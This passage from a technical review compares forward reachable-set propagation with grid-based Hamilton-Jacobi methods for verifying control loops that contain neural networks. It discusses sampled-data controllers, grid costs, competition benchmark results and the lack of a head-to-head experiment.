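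The network's Lipschitz constant affects how fast boxes grow. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, study a network that acts continuously. Without a disturbance, they prove that the distance r from a true trajectory to the sides of the computed box satisfies

r(t) ≤ exp(ct)·r(0) + L_u·ε·(exp(ct) − 1)/c

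where ε is the verifier's largest error in bounding the command and L_u measures how strongly the command affects the plant's box bounds. The rate c is at most c₀ + L_u·L_N, where c₀ is the rate for the plant alone and L_N is the Lipschitz constant of the computed network bounds.

This resembles the exponent L_x + L_u·L_π that limits the slope of V, but c describes boxes rather than trajectories. For the rotating square, c is 1 per radian, which gives a factor of exp(2π) over a full turn, even though no two trajectories move apart. When c is negative, the error from the initial box decays.

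Harapanahalli and colleagues use this result to split boxes only where and when they grow quickly. On a car model with four state variables, this reduced the volume of the final enclosure from 1.99 to 1.69 and the runtime from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds, compared with splitting only at the start.

### Controllers that hold their commands

In the standard closed-loop equation, π updates the command continuously, whereas the competition's controllers hold each command until the next sample. This difference can change whether a property holds. In the 2026 round, three of the four tools proved that the single pendulum's angle is between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback. With continuous feedback, a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set had not reached that range after 0.5 seconds. These results can both be correct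 because they concern different loops.

The attitude control results are less clear. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that immrax found a counterexample there too. The 2026 results table again lists the property as violated, but according to the accompanying text, immrax verified it.

Sampling can also make a safe loop unsafe. Suppose the cart uses the reversed controller from example 2, π(x) = −clip(10x, −1, 1), and fails if it is 0.12 metres or more from 0. With continuous feedback, a cart that starts at 0.1 moves smoothly toward 0. If the controller holds its command for 0.25 seconds, the cart moves left at 1 m/s for the whole period and ends at −0.15, inside the failure set. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) gives the same warning for controllers that must reach a goal and avoid obstacles.

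Without a disturbance, the discrete-time recursion from the previous section represents the held command exactly and adds no state variables. To catch failures between samples, it only needs to replace l(x) with the smallest value of l during each sampling period. The program simulates one period from every grid node, stores this smallest value and the final state, and then only needs to interpolate. For the single pendulum, a grid with 101 nodes per variable requires 10,201 short simulations and 20 rounds of interpolation.

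The exact calculation takes more computation when there is a disturbance. The worst disturbance depends on the command being held, so the solver has to treat u as an extra state variable that is set to π(x) at each sampling instant and stays constant between samples. This adds one grid dimension per control input. For the taxiing aircraft, 101 nodes for the steering command would increase the grid from about 1 million to 104 million nodes. If the sampling instants can vary, the time since the last sample becomes another state variable.

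A method that needs less computation treats the held command as a response to an outdated measurement. If state variable xᵢ changes at a rate of at most Sᵢ and the sampling period is δ, the measurement of xᵢ differs from its current value by at most Sᵢδ. The held command is therefore π(x + e) for some error e within these bounds, which is the form that RoVer-CoRe handles. The resulting Hamiltonian is sound for the sampled loop and needs no extra dimensions, but it is pessimistic because it lets the error take any value within the bounds at any time. For the taxiing aircraft with perfect perception and 25 images per second, the bounds would be about 9 centimetres sideways and 0.9 degrees in heading.

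Sampling also brings the network's kinks back into V. In continuous time, a ReLU leaves no kink in the flow if the trajectory crosses its activation boundary at non-zero speed. With a held command, example 1 moves the cart from x to x + δ(1 + max(0, x)) in one period, and the slope of this map jumps from 1 to 1 + δ at x = 0. With one period left, V has the same kink. At ten samples per second, the slope jumps by 10 percent, and the jump shrinks to zero with δ. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that the flow under a held command is Lipschitz but not smooth.

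Controllers that choose from a list of actions are easier to analyze in discrete time. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, networks score nine advisories and the system issues the one with the highest score. At each step, CROWN-Reach checks that the same advisory scores highest for every state in the set. If it does, the jump between advisories doesn't affect that set.

### What a grid costs

The grid for the taxiing aircraft has three variables and about 1 million nodes, and the grid for the indoor robot has five variables and about 24 million nodes. A grid with 100 nodes in each of six variables would have 10¹² nodes. Storing V alone would take 4 terabytes in single precision, about four times the memory of the competition's server. Bounding a network's output at every node would take about 200 days at the rover study's speed, and rendering a camera image for every node would take about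 700 years at the indoor robot's rendering speed.

Eight of the 12 competition benchmarks have at most four state variables, so each needs a grid of 10⁸ nodes or fewer at this resolution. The two benchmarks with 12 variables would each need 10²⁴ nodes.

Some problems can be solved with fewer variables than their equations contain. Cruise control has six: the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The network and the safety condition use the positions only through the distance between the cars, which removes one variable. The lead car always receives the same braking command, so its speed at each moment is known to within 0.2 m/s. A designer could treat that uncertainty as a disturbance and solve for the distance and the second car's speed and acceleration, on a grid of about a million nodes.

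In other problems, 100 nodes per variable are not enough. The cart-pole controller must bring the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity to within 0.001 of zero. If a grid covers only the cart's initial range of ±0.1 with 101 nodes, the nodes are 0.002 apart, which is the full width of the goal. Placing ten nodes across the goal in each of the three variables would make the grid roughly 1,000 times larger. Forward propagation doesn't have this problem, because it follows one set and its precision doesn't depend on a fixed grid spacing. Its difficulty with the cart-pole more likely comes from the number of control steps, as Sasaki and colleagues suggest.

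### The approaches side by side

The table compares forward propagation, as the competition tools use it, with a grid solution of the closed-loop equation.

| | Forward set propagation | Closed-loop Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Is every state in one initial set safe? | How close does the loop come to failure from each state? |
| Tightness | Overestimates the set, and errors can grow at each step | Approaches the exact solution as the grid gets finer |
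| Soundness | Sound if every enclosure is sound | Approximate unless the method adds error bounds |
| State variables | Up to 12 in the competition | About six at most |
| Network size | At most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers in the competition | Any network that the program can evaluate at every node |
| Access to the network | Usually needs the weights | Needs only outputs, unless the network's input contains an error |
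| Steep network | Widens the enclosures | Can make V steep, which requires a finer grid |
| Non-convex sets | Needs splitting or special set types | Represents them directly |
| Counterexamples | Needs separate simulations | Gives unsafe starting states and the worst disturbance |
| Held commands | Built in for most tools | Needs one of the changes described above |

Forward propagation gives a proof much more directly than a grid solver, which needs added error bounds. If a tool correctly encloses the network's output and the plant's motion, its result is sound, even if it is loose.

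However, as with enclosures of backward sets, an overlap does not prove that the loop is unsafe. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one violates the requirement, encloses that run rigorously to rule out numerical error. JuliaReach disproved the airplane's property by starting from the highest value of every variable, which led to a violation within seven control periods.

Some forward methods don't need the weights. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, treat each state variable at a chosen time as an unknown function φ of the initial state. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, then between two simulated starting points a and b it cannot fall below

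(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2

The DeepNNC method adds simulations where this bound is lowest until the bound is close to the smallest simulated value. It calculates the reachable set at each time directly from the initial set, so it has no wrapping effect. On six small benchmarks, it was on average 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0, a tool based on Taylor models.

Its guarantee depends on K, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite K exists because over one sampling period two trajectories separate by at most a factor of (1 + L_u·L_π·δ)·exp(L_x·δ). But to keep the method black-box, they estimate K as the steepest slope seen so far times a safety factor. Sampling could miss a narrow spike in the policy, and the computed set would then be too small. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain initial variables.

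### Two criticisms and the missing experiment

The two research communities have each criticized the other's method. In 2021, Everett and colleagues wrote that traditional approaches such as Hamilton-Jacobi methods "do not consider NNs in the loop". This may have been true of the usual tools, but Gupta and Hwang's study had already shown that the Hamilton-Jacobi equation can be applied to loops containing a neural network. Harapanahalli and colleagues list the Hamilton-Jacobi approach among the tools that could enclose the plant's motion as part of a forward propagation.

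Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that set propagation is often too conservative to certify safe systems, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability aims to compute the optimal set. The competition results partly support this criticism. Several benchmarks remain undecided even though the controller appears to work in simulation, and CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces. But the tools proved the required property for most of the benchmarks, often within ten seconds. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also gives the optimal set only when solved exactly, and a grid-based solution is an approximation. For neural networks, RoVer-CoRe uses a propagation tool to bound the commands at each grid node, which introduces some of the same conservatism.

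No published experiment appears to have run both methods on the same loop. Lin and colleagues compared their method only with random simulation, and none of the competition's recent entrants solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The taxiing studies come closest. Katz and colleagues used a set-based verifier and Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid for the same kind of controller, but the two studies used different camera models, so their results cannot show which method is tighter.

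The single pendulum would be an easy first test. The recursion above would give a value for every starting state on the grid, and solving the continuous equation could show how much of the initial set fails when the controller doesn't hold its command. Forward propagation would take 720 runs to cover the same region (angles from −π to π and velocities from −2 to 2) with initial boxes of the benchmark's size. That is about eight minutes with CROWN-Reach if each run takes as long as the published one. Boxes on the boundary between safe and unsafe states would need further splitting, and the area left undecided after a given time would measure how much the conservatism matters.
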